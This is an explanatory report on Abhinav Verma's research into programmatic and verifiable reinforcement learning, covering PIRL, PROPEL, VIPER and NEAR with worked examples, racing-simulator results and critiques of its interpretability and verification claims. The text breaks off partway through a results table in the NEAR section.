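# Abhinav Verma on programmatically interpretable and formally verifiable reinforcement learning

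## Verma's career and his case for policies written as programs

Abhinav Verma is a computer scientist at Pennsylvania State University who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a machine learns from rewards how to act. Many recent systems store what they learn in a neural network, a large formula with so many numerical settings that nobody can tell what it will do by reading it. In Verma's systems, the learned behavior is instead a short program, or a network guarded by such a program. He argues for this format because people can read a program and other software can prove facts about it.

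### Reinforcement learning, programs and proofs

Reinforcement learning could train a controller that sets the power of a house's electric heater once a minute. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the air temperature, the heat in the walls and the weather. The action is the power setting. After each action, the controller receives a reward, a number the designer defines to reflect what the occupants want. The reward might be one point for every minute near 20 degrees, minus the cost of the electricity. A policy is the rule the controller uses to choose an action from what it observes. The controller learns by trying out actions and changing the policy to increase the total reward.

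In his doctoral thesis, *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Verma models such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes. In these models the next state depends, with some randomness, only on the current state and the action, and the learner sees only part of the state: a thermometer measures the air but not the walls. The learner therefore works from its history, the sequence of observations and actions o₀, a₀, …, oₖ up to the present, and a policy π is a function from histories to actions. Its value is the expected sum of rewards,

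R(π) = E[ Σᵢ γⁱ Rᵢ ], for i = 0, 1, 2, …

where Rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ, a constant between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A neural policy is a neural network that passes sensor readings through layers of weighted sums to compute an action, such as a power setting. The neural method that Verma and his co-authors most often compare with their programs is DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient). It trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate the long-run reward of those actions, and adjusts the first to raise the estimate.

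A programmatic policy for the same heater might switch it off if the window is open and otherwise run a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller with a target of 20 degrees. A PID controller, a standard tool in control engineering, adds three terms that depend on the current gap between reading and target, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the reading is changing. Each term has a weight, or gain, that someone has to tune.

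The vocabulary of the program comes from a domain-specific language, a small programming language designed for one kind of task. Verma's has operators that take the latest reading from a sensor's history, add up past readings, compare values and choose between branches. A person then narrows the options with a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. His example is a designer who knows that switching among PID controllers will work, but does not know the gains or the conditions for switching. The sketch fixes the form and leaves those blanks. If ⟦S⟧ stands for the set of programs that a sketch S permits, the learning problem becomes

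e* = argmax R(e), over all e in ⟦S⟧,

or in words: find the permitted program with the highest expected reward. The goal is the one that ordinary reinforcement learning has, with a smaller set of candidates. That smaller set is harder to search, however. Nudging a network's weights changes its behavior a little, so a learner can climb toward higher reward in small steps, whereas exchanging one condition in a program for another can change everything at once. Verma's first algorithms are ways around that difficulty.

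Formal verification means using software to prove that a system has a stated property for every input that a model covers. Suppose the property is that a heater's power is zero whenever the air is above 25 degrees. A tester would try a few hundred temperatures. A verification tool treats the temperature as an unknown, turns the program and the property into a logical formula, and searches for any value that violates the property. If the tool shows that no such value exists, the property holds for every temperature the model covers.

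### From mathematics to Penn State

Verma was born in New Delhi and studied mathematics before turning to computer science. He took a bachelor's degree at the University of Delhi and master's degrees at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and the University of Oregon, then worked at Wolfram Research, the company that makes Mathematica. His doctoral adviser was Swarat Chaudhuri, a co-author on all four systems this report examines. While at Rice University in Houston, Verma wrote *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis* (2019), a two-page outline of his planned thesis. He completed his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in August 2021. A fellowship from J.P. Morgan's AI research group supported his final year.

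Verma was a postdoctoral researcher in Thomas Henzinger's group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria before joining Penn State in the summer or early fall of 2022, according to Penn State's *28 new faculty members join the College of Engineering*. Penn State's *CSE Faculty* listed him as an assistant professor in May 2026. In AIhub's *Extending the reward structure in reinforcement learning* (2026), Tanmay Ambadkar, one of his doctoral students, described work on constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent must collect reward while staying within set limits.

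The systems that support his argument date from his doctoral years. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduced PIRL, which learns a racing controller as a readable program. PROPEL and NEAR use neural networks in program search in two different ways, and REVEL keeps an agent provably safe while it learns.

### Four drawbacks and four benefits

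Verma starts from concerns about trust in machine learning. In *Research Statement*, an undated summary of his work and plans, he writes that bad outcomes from deployed systems have reduced public confidence and in some cases led to "death and disability". He blames four properties of neural networks, and for each he names a benefit of programs: the networks are hard to interpret, hard to verify, unreliable from one training run to the next, and do not use what people already know about the task. The list grew over time. In the 2019 outline, he aimed only at interpretability and verifiability and did not yet include reliability among the benefits.

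Verma argues that neural networks are hard to interpret, so engineers cannot easily audit or debug them. He contrasts them with a learned program that controls a racing car's accelerator. The program is a single if-then-else statement that picks one of two PID controllers depending on whether the car is close to the middle of the track. The network that does a similar job has three hidden layers of 600 nodes each, which means 720,000 weights between the hidden layers alone if every node connects to every node in the next layer.

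The comparison depends on what the program's variables refer to. The racing program uses only two of its 29 available sensors, engine speed and position on the track, and a reader knows what both are. If the car had driven by camera, the program would have had to refer to pixels, and a rule such as "if pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.3, brake" is legible but explains nothing. A program of ten thousand lines would also be no easier to audit than a network. Even in the short program, the gains of the PID controllers are bare numbers, so a reader can see when the car changes controllers but cannot tell by reading the program whether either controller is stable.

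In his thesis, Verma writes that the policy language "characterizes what we consider 'interpretable'". On that reading, any program in the language is interpretable by definition. But only tests with engineers can show whether they can read a program and predict what the car will do, or repair the program when it goes wrong.

Verma argues that programs are easier to verify than neural networks, partly because they can be smaller. In his view, networks lack the higher-level abstractions that would keep them small enough for automated reasoning tools, while those tools can already handle compact programs. He grants that other researchers have verified networks directly, including networks for airborne collision avoidance, but objects that their techniques scale badly.

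Verma proved that, for one learned accelerator program, the last two acceleration commands differ by at most 0.63 if the engine-speed readings have changed by less than 0.003 in total over the last six readings. For a program from a later method, the solver Z3 checked a smoothness property in 0.49 seconds. These proofs cover every possible sequence of readings and were easy to obtain. But they concern only the program, not the track, the tires or other cars, so a car could satisfy the proven properties and still hit a wall. Proving that the car stays on the road would require a mathematical model of how the car moves, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model. The desired property would also have to be stated in logic, which is easy for "stays within the track edges" but not for "drives considerately".

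Verma's most direct numerical evidence against neural policies concerns reliability. He trained DDPG on five tracks of TORCS, a car racing simulator, 25 times per track, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a run. On DDPG's two easiest tracks, 24 and 28 percent of runs ended in a crash, and on its hardest, 92 percent did. Two other well-known neural methods, PPO and TRPO, never learned to finish the tracks. He argues that the building blocks of a programming language act as regularizers, which hold the learner back from erratic solutions.

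That is plausible, but much of the steadiness seems to come from the PID controllers the language is built around. In the same results, the simple, unlearned PID controller used as the starting point did not crash in any run. It was also very slow, taking about four times as long per lap as DDPG on the first track. PID controllers draw on decades of engineering that already keeps cars on roads, and the benefit should shrink in tasks without such ready-made components.

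The last item on the list is domain knowledge. Verma writes that neural models "lack the ability to bias the learner with commonsense knowledge", which is too strong as a general claim. The designers of image-recognition networks build in the assumption that neighboring pixels belong together, and Verma himself notes that pre-training on related tasks can convey knowledge of a domain, though it takes a great deal of computation. A narrower version of the claim holds up better, because an engineer who believes that a PID controller is right for steering can write that belief into a sketch in one line but has no comparably direct way to write it into a network's weights.

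The drawback is that somebody must write the sketch and get it right. The search returns the best program that the sketch allows, so it cannot find a good one if no short program in the language does the job well. Verma acknowledges the labor involved, and his list of future work includes creating building blocks with "proven efficacy for certain tasks", domain by domain.

Verma regards the attempt to deal with all four problems together as distinctive. He points out that interpretability tools leave a network as hard to verify as before, and that the usual methods of regularization introduce biases that are themselves hard to interpret. In the research statement he goes further and writes that the published work yields models free of these shortcomings "without sacrificing performance". His thesis supports a weaker claim, because the programs that PROPEL found in his high-level language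 gave up speed for steadiness, though that is often a good trade. On three of the five tracks, their median lap times were between 19 and 46 percent slower than DDPG's. On the other two, DDPG crashed in most runs and the programs usually finished. Verma also counts regression trees as programs. These make decisions through nested yes-or-no questions about sensor readings, and although they are less readable, they beat DDPG's time on two of the three tracks where DDPG was dependable.

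### Understanding, transfer and safety

The argument claims that people can understand the policy, that it will work in conditions it did not meet in training, and that its safety can be proved. One of these claims can be true of a policy when another is false. The heater's two-line program is easy to understand but may still let the pipes freeze in a house with thinner walls. A decision tree with five thousand branches may be too large for any reader to understand, yet a solver could prove that it never exceeds a given power. A policy could also work well in every house where it is tried, even if nothing about it has been proved.

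Each claim needs different evidence. To show that people understand a policy, researchers have to test whether they can predict or correct its behavior. To show that it transfers, they have to run it in new settings. Verma reports that his programs crashed less than DDPG on unfamiliar tracks, but concedes that their ability to generalize "still leaves much room for improvement". A safety claim requires a stated property, a proof, and some reason to think that the model used in the proof matches the machine.

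His published case for programmatic policies concerns control, which means repeatedly turning a modest number of sensor readings into commands such as steering and acceleration. Beyond the racing simulator, Verma describes work in progress on a small physical race car and on collision avoidance in an F-16 simulator from DARPA, the US military's research agency. None of this is evidence about language models, whose inputs and outputs are text and whose desired behavior is much harder to write as a formula. In the same document, he also mentions collaborations in progress outside control, on treating sepsis, on financial models and on RNA.

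When discussing medicine and finance, Verma writes that regulators increasingly demand accountability for automated decisions. He cites the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection law and the rules on treatment plans in American medical liability law. In 2019 he had predicted that drug therapies discovered by deep reinforcement learning were unlikely to win approval as long as they came from a black box, and proposed translating them into programs that a medical expert could inspect. The system in his sepsis project recommends treatments to a physician, and he expects it to face fewer regulatory requirements as a result.

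Verma uses "catastrophic" for failures of deployed systems, and in one case for a quadcopter crash. His research statement contains no argument about advanced AI escaping human control.

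## PIRL, a racing controller learned as a readable program

PIRL, short for programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, is the problem of finding the program that earns the most reward while fitting a given sketch. Verma and colleagues posed the problem in 2018 and introduced a search algorithm for it, which they tested mainly on the racing simulator TORCS. They used its practice mode, which leaves out race strategy such as pit stops. The controller sets only the accelerator and the steering.

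Their sketch builds every program out of PID controllers. Each controller uses one sensor and has a target ε for its reading. If h₋₁ is the latest reading and h₋₂ the one before, the controller computes

P = ε − h₋₁

I = the sum of ε − h over the last five readings

D = h₋₂ − h₋₁

output = c₁P + c₂I + c₃D

The P term raises the output as the reading falls further below the target, and the I term builds up when a small gap persists. The D term counteracts the latest change, which keeps the controller from overshooting. Their gains are c₁, c₂ and c₃.

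A program is either a single controller or an if-then-else statement that chooses between two smaller programs. Its conditions compare weighted sums of the latest readings with zero.

### How the search works

Because small changes to a program can have abrupt effects, the algorithm NDPS (Neurally Directed Program Search) does not climb toward higher reward directly. It starts from an oracle, a neural policy that already drives well, and looks for a program that acts like it. The distance between the oracle e_N and a program e is

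d(e_N, e) = Σ ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖, over all h in H

where H is a collection of recorded histories. This compares the two policies one action at a time, so it is much easier to reduce than a lap's reward is to raise. The steps are:

1. Train the oracle with DDPG. Drive one lap with it and record what it observed and did.
2. List program templates that the sketch permits, with blanks for the constants, and fill the blanks so that each program imitates the oracle. Try the best imitators on the track and start from the one with the highest reward.
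3. Drive a lap with the current program. For every observation on that lap, compute what the oracle would have done, and add the pair to H.
4. Make variants of the program by blanking its constants, deleting some of its parts and regrowing them by the rules of the sketch, shorter versions first. Fill the blanks again and keep the variant closest to the oracle.
5. Drive a lap with the new program. If the reward went up, return to step 3. If it did not, stop and keep the previous program.

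Bayesian optimization fills in the blanks. It uses the values tried so far to build a statistical estimate of how the distance depends on the constants, then uses that estimate to pick the next values.

Step 3 comes from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an imitation-learning method that Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011. A half-finished program may steer toward a wall. The oracle never does, so a program trained only on the oracle's laps would see no examples of how to recover. The oracle stays fixed even if no permitted program can match it, a weakness that PROPEL later addressed.

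Newer systems use a language model to write templates. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) uses one to propose variations in an evolutionary search, and *Code to Control* (2026) takes program structures from a language model and tunes the constants numerically.

### One program, worked by hand

The best-known result of the search is the accelerator program for Aalborg, the harder of two training tracks. In simplified notation it is:

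if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001, then ε = 0.44, else ε = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × P + 0.01 × I + 48.79 × D

TrackPos is the car's distance from the center line, and P, I and D are calculated from RPM, the engine speed. Suppose the car is on the center line and RPM has been steady at 0.40 for five steps. Then P is 0.04, I is five times that, or 0.20, and D is zero. The output is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0 = 0.161, a gentle push on the accelerator. Off the center line, the target is 0.40, so at the same RPM all three terms and the output are zero.

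If the latest reading on the center line had been 0.41 instead, the D term would have been 48.79 × (−0.01) = −0.488 and the total would have been −0.367. The program mostly resists changes in engine speed.

The car drives almost everywhere with the target of 0.40, although the program is easy to misread as having one mode for the middle of the road and another for the sides. TORCS scales TrackPos so that the edges of the track are at −1 and 1. On a track 10 meters wide, the car therefore counts as being in the middle only within 5 millimeters of the center line. In the program for the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, the band is a tenth as wide. When Verma and colleagues repeated the search without if statements, the resulting program lapped that track only 0.04 seconds slower. On Aalborg the difference was about six seconds, though some of that may come from different constants.

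The matching steering program uses only TrackPos, with a target of zero. Neither program uses any information about the road ahead, so the car cannot slow down before a bend and has to keep to an engine speed that works for the whole track. The engine-speed targets are 0.64 and 0.60 for CG-Speedway-1, and 0.44 and 0.40 for the more difficult Aalborg. The sketch treats the target as a known constant, so these values may have been chosen by hand.

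### Results on the track

The network was faster on both training tracks. Over a three-lap race on CG-Speedway-1, it averaged 54.27 seconds a lap, while the program averaged 61.56. On Aalborg, the network took 109.66 seconds and the program took 158.87, which is 45 percent longer.

Verma and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the oracle, the search found a program for CG-Speedway-1 with a lap time of 2:07.09, but none for Aalborg within the twelve-hour limit. Without the sketch, or without the added data of step 3, it found no program that could finish a race on either track. The method therefore depends heavily on what a person puts into the sketch.

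The program's advantage was steadier steering. The standard deviation of its steering commands was 0.13 on CG-Speedway-1 and 0.25 on Aalborg, against 0.60 and 0.90 for the network. It also drove farther before crashing when sensors were faulty. The experimenters blocked the RPM and TrackPos readings at random, choosing those two because the program relies on them. With each blocked half the time on CG-Speedway-1, the network crashed after 21 meters and the program after 1,976. With each blocked 90 percent of the time, the network crashed after 17 meters and the program after 200.

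Without further training, the programs finished the race on all four unseen tracks, while the network crashed on every one.

The network scored higher than the program in each of three simpler control games. The program met the official standard for solving MountainCar, where a weak car must rock itself up a hill, but fell short in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole.

### What the proofs cover

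Verma and colleagues proved limits on how fast the commands can change and on how large they can get. For the Aalborg accelerator program, if RPM changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the last two acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. The program is short enough to check this by hand. The D term can shift the output by at most 48.79 × 0.006 = 0.293 and the P term by 0.024. A switch between the two targets adds 0.161, for a total of 0.478.

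For steering, the paper reports a limit of 0.11 under the same condition on TrackPos. This does not fit either of its steering programs. If the car has been at position 0 and moves to 0.005, the D term alone changes the Aalborg command by 49.98 × 0.005 = 0.25. One of the published numbers is probably a misprint.

Whenever RPM is between 0 and 1 and TrackPos is between −1 and 1, the steering command stays between −101.08 and 101.08 and the acceleration between −54.53 and 53.03. TORCS already clips commands to its own range, and the paper acknowledges that these limits are not very useful there.

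Neither property rules out a crash, since both concern only the program. Verma and his co-authors could not verify the network for comparison because they knew of no verifier that could handle one of its size in reasonable time.

### Why the programs transferred

The obvious reading of the results on unseen tracks is that programs generalize better than networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, proposed a simpler explanation: the programs survived because they drove slowly. To test it, they trained DDPG again with a more cautious reward,

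β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the center line. The original experiments had β = 1. With β = 0.5, speed along the track earns half as much, but the penalties for drifting stay the same.

| Track | Program (NDPS) | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01.56 | 0:54.27 | 1:17 |
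| CG track 2 | 1:40.57 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 (76% of runs finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51.59 | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38.87 | 1:49.66 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16.68 | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19.77 | crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 (100%) |

The percentages leave out the runs that never learned the training track. Only 13 of 30 runs learned CG-Speedway-1, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. These failures support Verma's separate complaint that neural methods are unreliable from one run to the next, but they matter less for transfer, because an engineer can see which runs failed in training and discard them. Most of the remaining networks handled new tracks, and those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three of theirs. But four runs are very few, and a method that transferred only half the time would have a one in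 sixteen chance of succeeding in all four.

The experiment shows that a network can transfer when its reward favors caution, so using a network did not make the 2018 crashes inevitable. It does not show how a faster program would perform, because Rajabpour and colleagues took the NDPS figures from the original paper and did not rerun the search. They conjecture that programs from NDPS and PROPEL would also stop generalizing if the search made them faster on the training tracks. This is plausible because two constants in the accelerator program keep its target engine speed low, which is a form of caution. Rajabpour and colleagues present their TORCS experiment as a retest of PROPEL too, but give no separate figures for it.

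Another part of the programs' advantage may come from their limited inputs. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had trained policies for Karel, a robot in a small grid world, and found that learned programs did better than neural policies on grids of 100 by 100 cells. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simple network that received only what the programs could sense, the cells around the robot, plus its last action. It scored perfectly on four of the five tasks on the large grid. In a parking task, neither programs nor networks generalized reliably, with 2 of 30 programs and none of 15 networks solving every test case.

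They did find one task where a program succeeded and networks failed: a maze with corridors two cells wide, where following a wall no longer works and the robot has to remember where it has been. They trained on mazes of 20 by 20 cells and tested on mazes of 100 by 100. Networks with a memory component reached the goal in about one case in ten at either size. They generated the program with FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code to raise its score. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores outward from the start until it reaches the goal. This program solved every test maze.

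This fairly demonstrates that an algorithm can work at any size, but the comparison was uneven. The program received the full map of walls and the goal's position, while the networks received only their immediate surroundings. FunSearch ran only once, and its language model's training data almost certainly included many examples of breadth-first search.

### Can people read the programs?

Verma and colleagues did not test their programs with readers. They write that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and call their programs "human-readable by construction". Researchers still commonly make this argument. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls a policy inherently understandable when it is "interpretable by its form". He lists PIRL separately, among programs that imitate an opaque policy. But in PIRL the program itself drives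 the car, so a reader is at least studying the real controller.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, named the PIRL paper as an example of work that shows a program and simply claims that it is interpretable. They pointed out that a neural network is also a program in a suitable language. In their own test, one copy of GPT-4 explained a program in plain words, a second rebuilt the program from the explanation, and a score measured how similarly the two programs behaved. For 20 learned programs that play a strategy game, the rebuilt versions chose the same action 94 percent of the time. After the experimenters added 23 useless lines to each program, agreement fell to 73 percent, no better than for a different program picked at random from the same set. So a program's form alone does not make it clear. Bashir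 and her co-authors still regard studies with people as the gold standard.

Another approach is to measure the program itself. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) rewrote policies of several types as plain Python. They used running time to estimate the effort of working out one action, and file size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. Decision trees ran faster than networks, but a small network could have a smaller file than a tree. The best compromise between score and simplicity was a network in a moon-landing game and a tree in Pong. The racing program would do well on both measures, but neither would reveal that one of its branches is almost never used. Researchers still rely on size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) judges its trees by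 the same kind of measure, and *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits the depth of its programs because "large programs are hard for humans to understand".

Studies with people are rare, and the newest one is weak. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, gave 50 people a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man and asked them four times to work out its next action. They show the answers only in charts. The inputs are unnamed numbers from a neural network, so a participant could answer correctly without knowing what was happening in the game. The questions also do not fit the tree in the paper, which starts with a test of feature 13, because they supply only features 2, 4 and 12. Those are the features in the worked example of *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), which describes the same test with 30 participants.

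Trivedi and colleagues came closer to testing understanding by asking people who could program, but did not know Karel or its language, to improve flawed programs by changing at most five statements, and then at most three. They conclude that such users can diagnose and improve the programs. Karel's vocabulary helps, because "front is clear" and "turn left" are easier to understand than a gain of 48.79. Readers who feel that they understand a program may also be wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested programmers on short logical statements in Python about what a piece of code should achieve, and reports that they judged the statements poorly and were too confident in their judgments.

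The accelerator program would also make a good test. Engineers could read it, estimate how much of a lap the car spends in each branch, and check their estimates in the simulator.

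## PROPEL and NEAR, two ways to use neural networks in program search

NDPS, the algorithm that found the 2018 racing programs, searches for the permitted program closest to a fixed neural oracle. The closest program is not necessarily the best. Suppose the oracle brakes late because it can steer precisely through a bend. A program that copies the late braking but cannot match the steering will leave the track, so a program that brakes early would do better.

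A small example puts numbers on the loss. Let a policy consist of two numbers, x and y, with the cost

J(x, y) = (x − y)² + (y − 1)²

A network may use any x and y, but a program must have y = 0. The best unrestricted policy is (1, 1), with a loss of 0. The program nearest to it is (1, 0), with a loss of 2. The program (0, 0) has a loss of only 1, because x = 1 helps only when y = 1.

The search can approach the better program from (1, 0) by repeatedly taking a small step downhill, ignoring the restriction, and then projecting onto the nearest permitted point. With a step size of 0.25, the first step leads to (0.5, 1) and the projection to (0.5, 0), where the cost is 1.25. The second round ends at (0.25, 0), where the cost is 1.0625. Each round halves x, so the cost approaches 1. The steps have to be small because going all the way downhill before projecting would lead back to (1, 1) and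 then to the poor program at (1, 0).

### VIPER and the mistakes that matter

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) kept the oracle fixed but changed how they measured imitation. Their algorithm, VIPER, trains a decision tree on the oracle's choices. It uses the oracle's Q-function, which estimates the total future reward after each possible action, to include states more often in the training data when a wrong action there would greatly reduce that reward.

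In one of their examples, the oracle earns T points. A policy that always goes left agrees with the oracle at almost every step but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees much more often, but its score is less than one point below the oracle's. VIPER's weighting favors the policy that goes right, even though counting disagreements would favor the other one.

Bastani and his co-authors also proved more about their trees than Verma had about the racing programs. For a toy version of Pong, they proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always comes back up within 40 steps, so the paddle never misses. The solver first found a counterexample, so they made the paddle slightly longer. Unlike the racing proofs, theirs covers the motion of the ball as well as the policy.

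VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, which is easy for a solver to handle but a lot for a person to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through the computations in VIPER's deep trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that the trees do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

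### How PROPEL works

PROPEL replaces the fixed oracle with one that changes along with the program. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, describe this loop:

1. Start with a program π. Either a person writes it, or the search produces it by imitating a neural policy.
2. Hold π fixed and add a neural correction f. The combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s), where s is the state and λ is a small constant that limits the correction. Train f with DDPG so that h earns more reward.
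3. Search for a program that imitates h, as NDPS does with its fixed oracle.
4. Make the result the new π and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the gradient step, which is possible because the correction can change gradually even though a program cannot. Step 3 is the projection. The combined policy stays close to a program, so it should be easier to imitate than an oracle trained without regard to programs.

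Verma and his co-authors analyze the loop as mirror descent, a family of optimization methods that take a gradient step in a large space and then map the result back into a permitted set. They mainly use squared distance, which turns mirror descent into the step-and-project procedure in the example.

### What the regret bound assumes

The same paper proves a limit on how far the programs fall short. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a policy, π₁ to π_T the programs from T rounds, and π* the best permitted program. Then

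E[ (1/T) Σ J(πₜ) ] − J(π*) = O( σ√(1/T + ε) + β )

The left side is the expected regret, which is how much worse the programs do on average than the best one. On the right, σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates (σ² bounds their variance), and β bounds their bias, or how far off they are on average. The search may miss the closest program, and ε bounds the distance between that program and the one it finds. The O hides constant factors.

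If ε is 0.01 and β is zero, the expression in brackets is about 0.14σ after 100 rounds and never falls below 0.1σ. More rounds therefore cannot eliminate the error caused by poor program search, but this error does not accumulate from round to round.

The main assumption is that cost is convex in the space of policies, meaning a blend of two policies never has a higher cost than the corresponding average of their costs. Driving can easily violate this. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but averaging the two steering commands sends it into the obstacle. The proof also needs a convex set of programs, which the paper obtains by allowing random choices among programs. The bound applies to the average over all rounds, while PROPEL returns the last program.

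Even under these assumptions, the short formula can mislead. The example with x and y has exact gradients and exact projections, so σ, β and ε are all zero and the formula appears to imply zero regret. But in the first two rounds, the cost is 0.25 and 0.0625 higher than the best program's. The full bound in the appendix includes a term for the steepness of the cost function, which the short formula omits. The theorem helps show which errors matter, but it is weak evidence that PROPEL finds the best racing program.

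### PROPEL on the track

Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on five TORCS tracks with 25 random seeds each. One version learned programs built from PID controllers, and the other learned regression trees. Both started from a simple hand-written PID controller. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of runs that crashed. "Crash" in place of a time means more than half the runs failed to complete a lap.

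| Method | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting controller | 312.92 (0%) | 322.59 (0%) | 244.19 (0%) | 340.29 (0%) | 402.89 (0%) |
| DDPG | 78.82 (24%) | 89.71 (28%) | 101.06 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| NDPS | 108.25 (24%) | 126.80 (28%) | 163.25 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| VIPER | 83.60 (24%) | 87.53 (28%) | 110.57 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
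| PROPEL, programs | 93.67 (4%) | 119.17 (4%) | 147.28 (12%) | 124.58 (16%) | 256.59 (16%) |
| PROPEL, trees | 78.33 (4%) | 79.39 (4%) | 109.83 (16%) | 118.80 (24%) | 236.01 (36%) |

PROPEL beat NDPS and VIPER on every track, but the comparison favors it. NDPS and VIPER imitated DDPG networks and had exactly the same crash rates as DDPG, while PROPEL started from a controller that was slow but never crashed.

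Verma and his co-authors also ran PROPEL from DDPG policies, which makes the comparison with NDPS fairer because NDPS started from DDPG too. On the first three tracks, the resulting programs took 97.76, 108.06 and 140.48 seconds, 10 to 15 percent less than NDPS, and this gain probably comes from PROPEL's loop. But 48 percent of the runs crashed on Aalborg, and the crash rates on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 were 68 and 92 percent, the same as DDPG's. The tree version crashed in most runs on each of these three tracks.

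PROPEL can finish the two hardest tracks because it starts from a hand-written controller that already could. The loop makes the controller faster there, cutting the lap on Ruudskogen from 340 seconds to 125. The lap-time results do not include a network that was trained to correct the same controller but never converted back into a program, so they cannot show whether that conversion helped or hurt.

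On two simpler tasks, where DDPG learned reliably, PROPEL's programs scored much closer to DDPG than the programs NDPS found by imitation. In a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, DDPG scored 97.16, NDPS 66.98 and PROPEL 95.63. In Pendulum, where the policy must swing a pendulum upright and scores closer to zero are better, DDPG scored −132.70, NDPS −435.71 and PROPEL −187.71.

The paper includes one of the accelerator programs. It has the same form as the NDPS program for Aalborg, and its engine-speed target is 0.45 near the center line and 0.39 elsewhere. The central band is wider than in that program, but it is still only 11 centimeters on a track 10 meters across. Z3's 0.49-second proof is for this program, and its limit of 0.63 on the change between the last two commands is loose. If the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.003 in total, the D term can change the command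 by at most 53.39 × 0.003 = 0.16, a switch of targets adds about 0.22, and the rest adds about 0.01, for a total of 0.39.

To test generalization, the experimenters ran each policy on the four tracks it had not trained on, which gives 20 pairings. PROPEL's programs completed a lap in at least half the runs in 10 pairings, its trees in 5 and DDPG in 2. Eight of DDPG's failures are weak evidence about generalization, because they come from networks trained on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, most of which could not finish the track they had trained on. Without those two training tracks, the programs succeeded in 5 of 12 pairings and DDPG in 2. DDPG was faster than the program in both of its successes, with times of 91 and 201 seconds in one of them. This fits the 2025 retest's explanation that cautious driving accounts for much of the programs' success on new tracks.

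### NEAR and the value of an unfinished program

PROPEL uses a network as a teacher, while NEAR (Neural Admissible Relaxation) uses networks to estimate how good an unfinished program could become. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020), which Verma co-authored, introduced NEAR for programs that classify sequences of data.

NEAR's search starts with an empty program and fills it in using the rules of a grammar. A partly filled program might be "if [gap] then [gap] else distance". Each rule adds to the program's structural cost, so longer programs are penalized, and the search aims to minimize structural cost plus prediction error. This is difficult because an unfinished program has no prediction error yet.

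NEAR puts a neural network into each gap and trains the whole thing on the data. A large enough network can imitate almost any code that might go into the gap, so the error with networks should be about as low as that of the best finished version, or lower. The estimated total is

f = g + h

where g is the structural cost so far and h is the error with networks in the gaps. A* search always extends the unfinished program with the lowest f. Branch-and-bound search discards an unfinished program when its f is higher than the total cost of the best finished program so far.

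Suppose the best finished program found so far has a total cost of 0.35. An unfinished program has g = 0.10 and, with neural networks filling its gaps, h = 0.28. Its f is therefore 0.38, so the search discards it and all its possible completions without training any of those completions. Another unfinished program has g = 0.10 and h = 0.12, so its f is 0.22 and the search keeps it.

The discarded program might have been the better one. Training may have stalled at an error of 0.28 when some completion had an error of 0.20 and an extra structural cost of 0.03, for a total cost of 0.33, less than the 0.35 of the program the search kept. A network may also be too small to imitate the missing code, and its error on a limited sample differs from its true error. Shah and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee: if h never exceeds the true remaining cost by more than ε, the search returns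 a program within ε of the best, though in practice nobody knows ε for a particular network. In the example, h was too high by 0.05, and the program the search kept cost 0.02 more than the completion it missed.

They tested NEAR on recordings of mice, fruit flies and basketball players. The programs had to recognize when one mouse sniffs another or when nothing of interest happens, tell apart seven fly actions, and identify the player with the ball. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three trials. F1 combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

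| Task | NEAR, branch-and-bound | NEAR, A* | Best of four other program searches | Recurrent neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
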